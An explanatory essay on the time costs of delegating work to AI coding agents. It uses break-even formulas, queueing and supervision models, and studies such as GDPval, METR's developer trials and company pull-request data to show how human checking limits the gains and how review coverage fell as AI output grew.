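Delegating a task takes up a person's time in three ways. They have to write the instructions, check the delivery and, if they reject it, do the work again. Delegation therefore saves time when:

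**instruction time + checking time + (probability of rejection × time to redo) < time to do the work oneself**

Suppose the researcher would need 8 hours to write and test the script by hand. Instructing the agent takes half an hour, and checking the delivery takes 3 hours, about as long as a careful reading of 600 lines. The researcher rejects 30% of such deliveries and then writes the script by hand after all. On average, delegation takes:

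**0.5 + 3 + (0.3 × 8) = 5.9 hours**

That saves 2.1 hours, or about a quarter of the working day. If checking took 5.1 hours instead of 3, the saving would disappear.

These hours are all the researcher's own time. The agent's running time takes up none of it as long as the researcher has something else to do, although starting more agents during the wait also means having more output to check.

The saving depends heavily on how often the researcher rejects the work.

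| Share of deliveries rejected | Average total | Time saved | Checking time at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 10% | 4.3 hours | 3.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 30% | 5.9 hours | 2.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 50% | 7.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 70% | 9.1 hours | −1.1 hours | 1.9 hours |

With a 3-hour check, delegation stops saving time when the researcher rejects more than 56% of deliveries.

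Allowing the full 8 hours to redo the work is pessimistic. If the only fault is a wrong file name, the researcher can correct it in a minute and run the script again. If the average repair took 2 hours, including rechecking the result, the total would fall from 5.9 hours to 4.1.

The order of the checks also matters, because a researcher who finds a fatal mistake early can stop reading. If they spent only 1 hour on the deliveries they rejected and 3 hours on the rest, checking would take 2.4 hours on average and the total would be 5.3 hours. This saving is another reason to look at the file names first.

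### Adding the cost of missed errors

So far, the calculation leaves out errors in accepted deliveries. To include them, the researcher can add the probability of a missed error, multiplied by the hours it would waste, to each side of the condition. Both sides need this term because people also make mistakes in code they write themselves.

Suppose 40% of deliveries contain a serious error and the 3-hour check catches three-quarters of these errors. The researcher then rejects 30% of deliveries, as before, and accepts another 10% that are wrong. (Reading alone would probably catch fewer, so the 3 hours would have to include other checks, such as running the script on a method with a known score.) Suppose also that the researcher misses a serious error in 5% of the scripts they write by hand, including those they rewrite after a rejection. The chance of a missed error with delegation is then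 10% plus 5% of 30%, or 11.5%.

Delegation now saves 2.1 hours but raises the chance of a missed error by 6.5 percentage points. **If a missed error would waste more than about 32 hours (2.1 / 0.065), the researcher should write the script by hand.** That could easily happen if two colleagues each spent half a week on a follow-up experiment because they believed the 74.0%.

The researcher can also choose how thoroughly to check. The next table compares three checks, assuming that a 1-hour check catches half of the serious errors and a 6-hour check catches 90%. The last two columns give the hours of work plus the expected hours lost to missed errors.

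| Plan | Hours of work | Chance of a missed error | Total if a missed error costs 4 hours | Total if it costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate, check for 1 hour | 3.1 | 21% | 3.9 | 11.5 |
| Delegate, check for 3 hours | 5.9 | 11.5% | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| Delegate, check for 6 hours | 9.4 | 5.8% | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Write it by hand | 8.0 | 5% | 8.2 | 10.0 |

For a quick plot that nobody else will see, a missed error might waste 4 hours, and the best option is to delegate and check briefly. For a result that other people will build on, writing the script by hand is slightly better than any other option. The 6-hour check is never the best choice, because it takes longer than writing the script and still leaves slightly more errors. Under these assumptions, a researcher who has to be as sure of the agent's script as of their own should write it themselves.

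If a better check let the researcher catch 90% of the errors in 3 hours rather than 6, delegation would take 6.4 hours, and writing by hand would be the better plan only if a missed error wasted more than about 200 hours. A faster agent would not change any of these totals.

The percentages are invented, and little is known about how the share of errors caught rises with the time people spend checking a real delivery. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured a similar relationship for an AI reviewer that checked AI drafts against company statements by looking up one line at a time. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. The first lookup helped most, and later ones added an average of 8 or 9 percentage points each. Having one model write the draft and another check it also took 3.2 times as long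 as having the checking model do the whole task. The task was artificial and nobody timed a person, but the result suggests that doing the work can be quicker than delegating and checking it.

The best plan also depends on who bears the loss from a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check, with separate losses for the worker and the institution when the task fails. In the table above, a worker who would lose 4 hours to a missed error would choose the 1-hour check. If the employer would lose 40 hours to the same error, it would prefer that the worker wrote the script by hand. A worker who sensibly considers only their own time may therefore check far too little for the employer.

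### Measured review times from GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this calculation with real data. It tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including software development, law and nursing. Experienced professionals supplied the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the models' output with a professional's without being told which was which.

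For the 220 tasks in the part of the benchmark that OpenAI made public, the professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do the work. OpenAI's monitoring software recorded how long experts took to grade a task the first time they saw it, and the average was 109 minutes. Reviewing therefore took about 27% as long as doing the task. The formula for the total time is:

**model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task by hand**

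The *win rate* is how often experts preferred the model's deliverable to the professional's. The formula leaves out the time spent writing instructions, because each task came with a full written request. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so the total is about 4 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes per task, a saving of about 44 minutes.

| Model | Win rate | Speed if nobody reviews the work | Speed with one attempt, then by hand | Speed with repeated attempts |
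|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

The speeds are relative to a professional working without AI, so GPT-4o's 0.87 means using it would have made the work slower. GPT-5 looks 90 times as fast as a person if nobody reviews its work, but only 1.12 times as fast when the time for review and rework is included.

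If one attempt saves time on average, so does trying again after a failure, provided the chance of success stays the same. With GPT-4o, one attempt loses time on average, so each further attempt loses more. In the running example, sending the script back until it passes would take an average of 3.5 ÷ 0.7 = 5 hours, compared with 5.9 if the person redoes it by hand after the first failure. A second attempt may do better because the person can improve the request, but it may also fail in the same way if the agent still lacks information about `questions_c`.

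The formula also shows why better models alone can't make this kind of work arbitrarily fast. Even if experts preferred the model's deliverable every time, someone who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one would work at most 3.7 times as fast as before. Any further gain would have to come from shorter reviews.

The estimate is rough and could be too low or too high. The formula assumes that every deliverable that doesn't win is redone from scratch, which makes the saving look too small, since experts most often judged GPT-5's losing deliverables acceptable but worse than the professional's. But the formula also treats the reviewer's verdict as correct, although two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that their calculation leaves out the consequences of such mistakes. The graders also compared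 at least two deliverables, so they had more to read than an ordinary reviewer, but they had an alternative answer to help them judge.

Writing the full request takes time too. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had difficulty inferring the missing context. A person who saves ten minutes by shortening the instructions may therefore lose more than that because they have to reject more of the model's outputs.

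All four models are now old. The more recent *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) timed professionals as they worked with AI on the same 220 tasks, instead of estimating the total from a formula. Experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 took about 23% less time on average than experts without AI, even counting the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and making corrections. By comparison, the 2025 formula gives a saving of about 11% for GPT-5.

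Using AI doesn't seem to have lowered the quality of the work. An AI judge found that another model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the experts' work about half as often when the experts had AI help. However, different people did the tasks with and without AI, so some of the 23% may reflect differences between the two groups. The experts with AI also used a chat website rather than an agent that could work alone for hours.

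*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) gives a broader estimate that in 47% of US occupations, today's models could make at least half of the tasks much quicker. The estimate comes from simulations, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a real person has to check the result.

### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on this question, found that AI made programmers slower. METR ran the experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which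 tasks the developers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The researchers watched recordings of the developers' screens and labeled the developers' activity at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.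 One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

These results fit the break-even condition well. The developers knew their projects thoroughly, so they could do the work quickly themselves. The AI lacked much of that knowledge, and they rejected more than half of what it produced as a result. Some evidence suggested that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Delegating could save time on an unfamiliar task. One developer who had never used a particular feature of the version-control program Git thought AI had saved him three hours.

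The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The second trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
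|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates now point to a saving, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 by hand. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

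Checking time has also become harder to measure. In the first trial, a developer usually worked on one task with one tool. In the second, some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the new data were only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement, and decided to redesign the study.

The change from a 19% slowdown to a probable time saving still suggests that, within a year, delegation began to save time for many experienced developers, even on projects they knew well. But neither trial measured the time lost to errors that turned up after a project had accepted the code.

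### Why people misjudge the balance

An older study may help explain why METR's first group of developers misjudged something they had just experienced. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) was among the first studies to measure directly how long people spend checking AI-written code. In it, 21 programmers did a short task with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines as a person typed. Straight afterwards, they watched a recording of their session and labeled each moment with one of 12 activities.

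Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity. Checking and editing combined took 34.3%. Even so, 17 of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster. They may have been right, but nobody did the tasks without Copilot for comparison.

Much of the checking was easy to overlook because it came in short bursts, often after the programmer had accepted the code. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion to see where it led and planned to check it later. Checking one of these suggestions took 3.3 seconds on average if only the time before acceptance was counted, and 15.2 seconds if later checks were included. A company that measured only how long these suggestions stayed on the screen would have missed most of the time spent checking them.

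The time that AI saves is much easier to notice than the time spent checking its work. A researcher who finds 600 finished lines of code can easily imagine the day it would have taken to write them. The 3 hours of checking might be spread across 40 minutes on the script before lunch, a search through the logs in the afternoon and a question to a colleague the next day. If a missed error comes to light a month later, the researcher may count the time spent dealing with it as part of a different task.

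Averages are also hard to judge from experience. In the running example, seven deliveries out of ten pass the check and take 3.5 hours each of the researcher's time, while the other three take 11.5 hours each. Somebody who thinks of a typical delivery will remember saving more than half a day, although the average saving is only 2.1 hours.

Forgetting the time spent on scattered checks can't be the whole explanation. Before the trial, Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from outside experts. Economists predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Neither group had done the tasks, so they had no checking time to forget. They may have relied on AI's impressive benchmark scores, or on earlier experiments in which it had sped up simpler programming tasks. The developers may also have found working with AI less tiring and mistaken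 that ease for speed.

A researcher who wants to know whether delegating saves them time should keep a record instead of relying on memory. For each delegated task, they could note the time they spent on instructions, checking and repairs, and any errors that appeared later. Estimating how long the work would have taken by hand is harder, but they could list twenty similar tasks and then flip a coin for each one to decide whether to delegate it. They need to finish the list before flipping any coins and include the tasks they would hate to do by hand, or the record will have the same gap as METR's second trial.

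## How checking work grows with the volume of output

The researcher could learn from a record of twenty tasks whether delegating one script saves time, but not what would happen if they delegated ten at once. Several agents can work in parallel, day and night, but the researcher has no more hours than before to check their work.

### Twice the output, twice the checking

The simplest assumption is that twice the output needs twice the checking. If one 600-line script takes 3 hours to check, two take 6 hours and ten take 30.

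Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model on this assumption. It treats a task as a series of decisions and adds up four kinds of human work: specifying what the agent should do, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into parts. Each takes a certain amount of effort per decision on average, so:

**human effort = (specifying + checking + correcting + dividing) × number of decisions**

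In this model, a better agent reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes a person twice the effort. Liang simulated tasks in which the agent could not predict what the person wanted for 30% of the decisions. If specifying one of those decisions takes 1 unit of effort, the average across all decisions was 0.84 units with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a more capable one. Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows from the model's assumptions, so the simulation is not evidence that real checking grows this way.

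More reliable agents may not reduce the checking each task needs if people give them longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep the chance of no errors between checks at 80% or more, a person has to check the work every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, they can check every 223 steps. That is about a tenth as many checks, but if the tasks also become ten times as long, each one needs about as many checks as before.

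### What makes checking grow faster

Checking work grows faster than output when the pieces of output affect each other. Suppose one agent corrects `load_questions` so that it keeps the long questions, while another writes a plotting script that assumes there are 900 questions. Each is fine by itself, but the plot will be wrong when the researcher combines them.

With *n* deliveries, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs that could conflict. The table is based on assumed checking times of 3 hours per delivery and 10 minutes per pair.

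| Deliveries | Pairs | Hours on deliveries | Hours on pairs | Total hours | Hours per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 28 | 24 | 4.7 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 120 | 48 | 20 | 68 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 496 | 96 | 82.7 | 178.7 | 5.6 |

Going from 4 deliveries to 8 roughly doubles the work, but going from 16 to 32 multiplies it by 2.6.

Conflicts between agents' changes are common in public projects. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as others. When the researchers tried to combine 747 pairs of these pull requests, conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that conflicts become much more likely as pull requests get larger.

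These figures cover only conflicts in the text, such as two changes to the same line. The software that combines changes detects these conflicts automatically, so they take time to fix but are hard to miss. The plotting script would cause no such conflict, because the two agents edited different files. *Keeping master green at scale* (2019), a summary of a paper about Uber's system, describes a similar problem at Uber, where thousands of engineers worked on shared code. Changes that had each passed their own tests could still fail together.

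Most pairs of changes don't need 10 minutes, however, because most changes are unrelated. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* describes a program that works out which parts of the code each change affects. If two changes affect separate parts, Uber treats them as independent and can test them in parallel. A researcher could get some of the same benefit by giving agents tasks that don't share files.

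Switching between deliveries also adds work. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe how a person supervising several robots has to choose which one to help, work out its situation, decide what it should do and then tell it. They expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grew, and thought that working out each robot's situation was probably the main limit on how many a person could manage.

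Each time a researcher returns to an agent's output, they have to recall what they asked for and which files matter. Suppose this takes 15 minutes and reading a script takes 3 hours. The researcher then needs 3 hours and 15 minutes to read the script in one sitting, but 4 hours to read it in four sittings while checking other agents' work in between.

Code can also change before anyone understands it. Suppose a researcher reads 200 lines an hour while an agent rewrites 50 lines an hour of the part they have already read. The amount left to check falls by only 150 lines an hour, so a 600-line script takes 4 hours instead of 3. If the agent rewrites 150 lines an hour, the script takes 12 hours, and if it rewrites 200, the researcher never finishes. The researcher can check a fixed copy instead, but will then have to check whatever the agent changed in the meantime.

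### What makes checking grow more slowly

Checking time grows more slowly when the outputs have a lot in common. Suppose a researcher needs ten evaluation scripts of 600 lines each, and 450 of those lines are identical in all ten. The first script takes 3 hours to read, but each of the others has only 150 new lines, which take 45 minutes. The total is just under 10 hours, compared with 30 hours for reading every script in full.

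This only works if the shared lines are identical. A file comparison program can confirm that in seconds, but an agent may write a slightly different loader each time unless the researcher tells it to reuse the first one. An error in the shared lines would affect all ten scripts, so those lines deserve the most careful reading.

Once the researcher has written the five questions with known answers, they can also use them to test every later script that reads questions in the same format. Liang notes that when a machine can check whether the output is correct, the work of human checking may hardly grow with the output's length.

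Familiarity with the code also helps, as in the COCOMO II example, so a researcher who keeps working on one project should get faster at checking, provided that the agents don't replace the code the researcher knows.

In the example with shared lines, each additional script still takes 45 minutes, so once there are many scripts, doubling their number takes about twice as long. Liang's model predicts that this is usual, because effort keeps growing in proportion to the task as long as a fixed share of decisions needs a person. He calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong. For example, if agents could learn what a person wants as they work, later decisions might need less and less explanation.

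### When deliveries have to wait

Even if every delivery takes the same average time to check, the time that deliveries spend waiting can grow much faster than their number. Engineers study this with *queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines. Its simplest standard model makes four assumptions:

- deliveries arrive at random moments, independently of each other, at a steady average rate;
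- one person checks them one at a time, in the order they arrived;
- checking times vary randomly around a fixed average, with many short checks and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution);
- no delivery leaves the line unchecked, and the person doesn't hurry when the line is long.

Suppose the researcher can check 2 deliveries a day. The average time from a delivery's arrival to the end of its check, called the *turnaround*, is:

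**mean turnaround in days = 1 / (2 − arrivals per day)**

| Arrivals per day | Share of checking time in use | Mean turnaround | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 day | 1 |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 days | 4 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 days | 19 |
| 2.0 or more | 100% | No stable average | Grows without limit |

Going from 1.6 to 1.9 deliveries a day adds 19% to the checking work but makes the turnaround four times as long. On a quiet day, the researcher runs out of deliveries to check and can't save the spare hours for later. They need spare hours to catch up after a busy day or a difficult delivery, and at 1.9 deliveries a day they have hardly any.

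When 2.5 deliveries arrive a day, the backlog grows by an average of half a delivery a day, or 10 deliveries in 20 working days. One developer in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing a complete piece of AI-written code took three to four times as long as generating it. If that estimate is typical, a single agent working without a break would produce enough code to occupy three or four reviewers.

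The model fits some situations better than others. If all the agents finish overnight, their deliveries arrive in a batch each morning, and most wait longer than the formula predicts. But a researcher who starts the agents personally can decide when work arrives, and can keep busy without letting the backlog grow by starting new tasks only when the line is short.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general model in which errors missed during checking later return as extra work for the same people. In its main example, a task takes 1 hour on average by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to check, but 15% of tasks come back and need more than 2 further hours on average. Tasks done with AI therefore take less time on average (0.85 hours), but the time each one takes is much less predictable.

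Whether this shortens the wait depends on how busy the team is. Under the formula, if an average of 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, each waits about 33 minutes when the work is done by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because a failed task delays everything behind it. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3 hours with AI, because even a small saving per task greatly shortens the wait when a team is this close to its limit. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

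These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they give managers a reason to record more than the average time per task. However fast AI produces output, it can relieve an overloaded team only if checking and later repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand, much as in the break-even calculation for a single task.

### The limit on a whole project

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 25 are checking. If agents do the other 75 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 7.5 + 25 = 32.5 hours, which is about 3 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the 25 hours of checking would remain, so the project could be at most 4 times as fast.

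This is *Amdahl's law*, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers that divide a calculation among several processors. For a project in which checking can't be made any faster, it gives:

**overall speedup = 1 / (checking share + remaining share / speedup of the rest)**

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time writing the code that describes a circuit, a tool that writes it 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast. An infinitely fast tool would raise this to 1.25.

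The law assumes the amount of checking stays the same. If the agents' code is harder to follow, or includes settings and helper functions that nobody asked for, the 25 hours will grow and the limit will fall.

| Hours of checking | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4 times |
| 37.5 | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 2 times |
| 100 | None |

In the last row, the researcher spends as long checking the agents' work as the whole project used to take.

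Extra output doesn't lower the limit if it is useful and separate. If the agents complete two projects that each need 25 hours of checking, the researcher can finish both in 50 hours, which is still four times the original rate. The rate will be lower if the researcher also has to check the projects against each other or keeps switching between them.

Amdahl's law also assumes that work happens one step at a time. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real projects rarely work this way. For example, the researcher could check the data-loading code while the agent trains a model, and finish sooner than the total hours of work would suggest. A faster agent may also make no difference. If the researcher checks the agent's output at nine each morning, a script ready at two is no more useful than one ready at six.

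### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers had to answer a similar question when robots began to work for long periods without instructions. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. In terms of agents, their formula is:

**number of agents = unattended time / attention time + 1**

*Unattended time* is how long an agent can work before it needs a person, and *attention time* is how long the person then spends on it. If an agent works for nine hours and its output takes three hours to check, one researcher can keep 9 / 3 + 1 = 4 agents busy. While one agent works, the researcher checks the output of the other three, and by then the first agent's output is ready to check.

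*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes this number as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. In a mixed group, each robot must be able to work alone long enough for the person to attend to all the others. An agent that needs an answer every two hours would often have to wait while the researcher finished a three-hour check.

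The formula also leaves the researcher no spare time. Four agents need 12 hours of attention in every 12-hour cycle, so if one check takes longer than expected, the other agents sit idle until the researcher reaches them. The backlog can't grow without limit, since there are only four agents. But the researcher has to sleep, and at six hours of checking a day, one round of four deliveries takes two days, however many of the agents finish overnight.

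Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula. They studied a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Some delays occurred because the person was busy with another drone, and others because the person had not noticed that a drone needed help. Their version is:

**number of agents = unattended time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1**

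If each agent waits an hour and a half on average, the researcher can supervise 9 / 4.5 + 1 = 3 agents instead of four. In the simulation, including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and failing to notice a problem was the largest cause. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would take up 75% of the researcher's time, so under that limit the researcher could supervise only two.

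A delay matters less for most agents than for a drone, which might crash. Agents can sometimes use the wait productively. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that has a question for a busy person and continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent can also search existing records, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer there.

Letting agents work unattended for longer may not allow a person to manage more of them either. If an agent could work for 90 hours instead of nine, the formula would give 31 agents, as long as each delivery still took three hours to check. But ten times as much work might take 30 hours to check, and the formula would again give four. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times are not independent, because a robot that works alone for longer may also need much more elaborate instructions.

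It is also hard to know how long an agent can safely work alone. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent can seem to be making progress because its accuracy rises every hour, even though it is testing every variant on the wrong file.

### Four ways to respond to overload

If agents deliver three scripts a day but a researcher can check only two, at three hours each, the researcher can let work wait, check less thoroughly, accept some work unchecked, or start fewer tasks.

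The table compares these responses over 20 working days. It is based on the earlier assumptions that 40% of deliveries contain a serious error and that a 3-hour check catches 75% of these errors, plus a new assumption that a 2-hour check catches 65%.

| Response | Accepted or rejected after a check | Not checked | Missed errors | Record in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let work wait | 40 | 20 in the backlog | 4 | More open pull requests, and a longer wait for the first review |
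| Check less thoroughly | 60 | None | 8 | Less review time per line, and more bug fixes later |
| Accept some work unchecked | 40 | 20 accepted | 12 | Approvals within moments or without a human reviewer, and more bug fixes later |
| Limit intake | 40 | 20 never started | 4 | Fewer new pull requests, and idle agents |

Holding work until someone can check it keeps errors out for now, but the delay gets longer every week. The project also changes in the meantime, so a script that was correct when it arrived may no longer fit the rest of the code.

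Quicker checks miss fewer errors in this example than leaving a third of the deliveries unread, but the researcher might do better by choosing which ones to leave unread. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the best policy is to skip work that seems unlikely to contain an error, and to skip more of it as the line grows, because every minute spent on one delivery delays the others. In one of their examples, the reviewer at first skips work with less than an 11% chance of an error, but that cutoff rises to 33% when risky work becomes more common and the line gets longer. So a sensible reviewer may check less when there are more errors to find, even without becoming tired or careless.

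Limiting intake prevents a backlog of unchecked work, but it leaves undone some work that the agents could have done. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that the amount left undone grows if demand keeps growing. Suppose a researcher can check 2 deliveries a day and wants to request 2 a day at first, with that number doubling every year. They can accept all of them at first, half after one year and an eighth after three. Any exception for urgent work also needs a limit, or a second backlog will form.

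Each of these records can have other explanations. Review time per line also falls when code becomes easier to read or AI reviewers take over part of the work, and a team may open fewer pull requests because it has less to do. A reviewer may read the code carefully and approve it without comment. A task that nobody started may leave no record.

The time from submission to approval is especially misleading by itself. When output doubles, it can stay the same either because the company has hired more reviewers or because each reviewer reads half as carefully. Planting known mistakes would help tell these apart, since reviewers should find a smaller share of them only if they have become less careful.

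## What happened to review in companies where agents raised output

Within a year, one mid-sized software company seems to have responded to overload by letting work wait, checking it less thoroughly and accepting some of it unchecked. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

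In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's accepted pull requests. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. In early 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 this had risen to 44.3, and AI had written about 90% of all the company's pull requests. Monthly spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

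### Whether AI caused the increase

The developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could use a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, comparing developers who were already using AI with those who weren't yet. Simply comparing 2025 with 2026 would have mixed the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed, including the pressure of the new goal.

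Suppose one developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26. Over the same period, a colleague who doesn't use AI goes from 20 to 22, perhaps because of the goal. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases, which is 4 pull requests. This estimate is right only if the first developer would also have gone from 20 to 22 without AI. In the real data, developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports that assumption. It could still be wrong if keen developers took up AI and changed their working habits in the same month.

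The main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. The gain from heavier use is less certain, because productive developers may simply use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but they are more confident that AI raised output than about how much.

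The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Judging by pull request titles, the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. These figures don't measure how useful the added code was. The gain was 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later and about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

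### More reviewing, but a smaller share reviewed

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The average pull request was also somewhat longer, so the number of lines per reviewer rose by a factor of about 2.4.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The results are approximate because the percentages and the growth figure may not start from the same month.

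| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | **100** | **310** |

By this calculation, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But output grew much faster, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

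Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer's approvals of this kind roughly doubled, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. This doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, but if they had examined the additional pull requests as closely as the earlier ones, they would presumably have commented on some of them.

AI reviewers might explain part of this. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, so an AI may have dealt with many problems before a person looked. We can't tell from the records whether this happened or people read the code hastily, but reviewers at another company told Newman and colleagues that their reviews had become less thorough than they wanted.

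### Where changes waited

He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a person's first response and took about 20% longer to get from that response to acceptance.

Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written code but did not ask for more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by contrast, found more rounds for AI-generated code. He and colleagues think reviewers were discussing the code more, rather than sending it back for more repairs. The AI-written changes may also have been harder to review in ways that their length doesn't reflect.

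Across the company, delays grew during 2025 and then shrank. At their peak, the slowest 10% of accepted pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved edit to acceptance. A manager who saw only the later improvement might conclude that reviewers had caught up.

For pull requests with written comments from a person, however, the corresponding time rose from 63 hours before the increase to 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped this slower review, some of them through automatic approval. If only the easier changes skipped it, the remaining ones would have been harder on average, so the 73-hour figure doesn't prove that reviewers were slower at the same work.

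Even accurate company figures for *cycle time*, the time a change takes to get through the whole process, call for caution, because cycle time can fall when people review less as well as when they review faster. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports that pull requests increased and cycle times fell at more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish sells software that measures engineering teams, so it benefits if managers believe such numbers.

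Meta had a similar problem on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%. Each developer therefore seems to have produced about three times as many lines. Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents.

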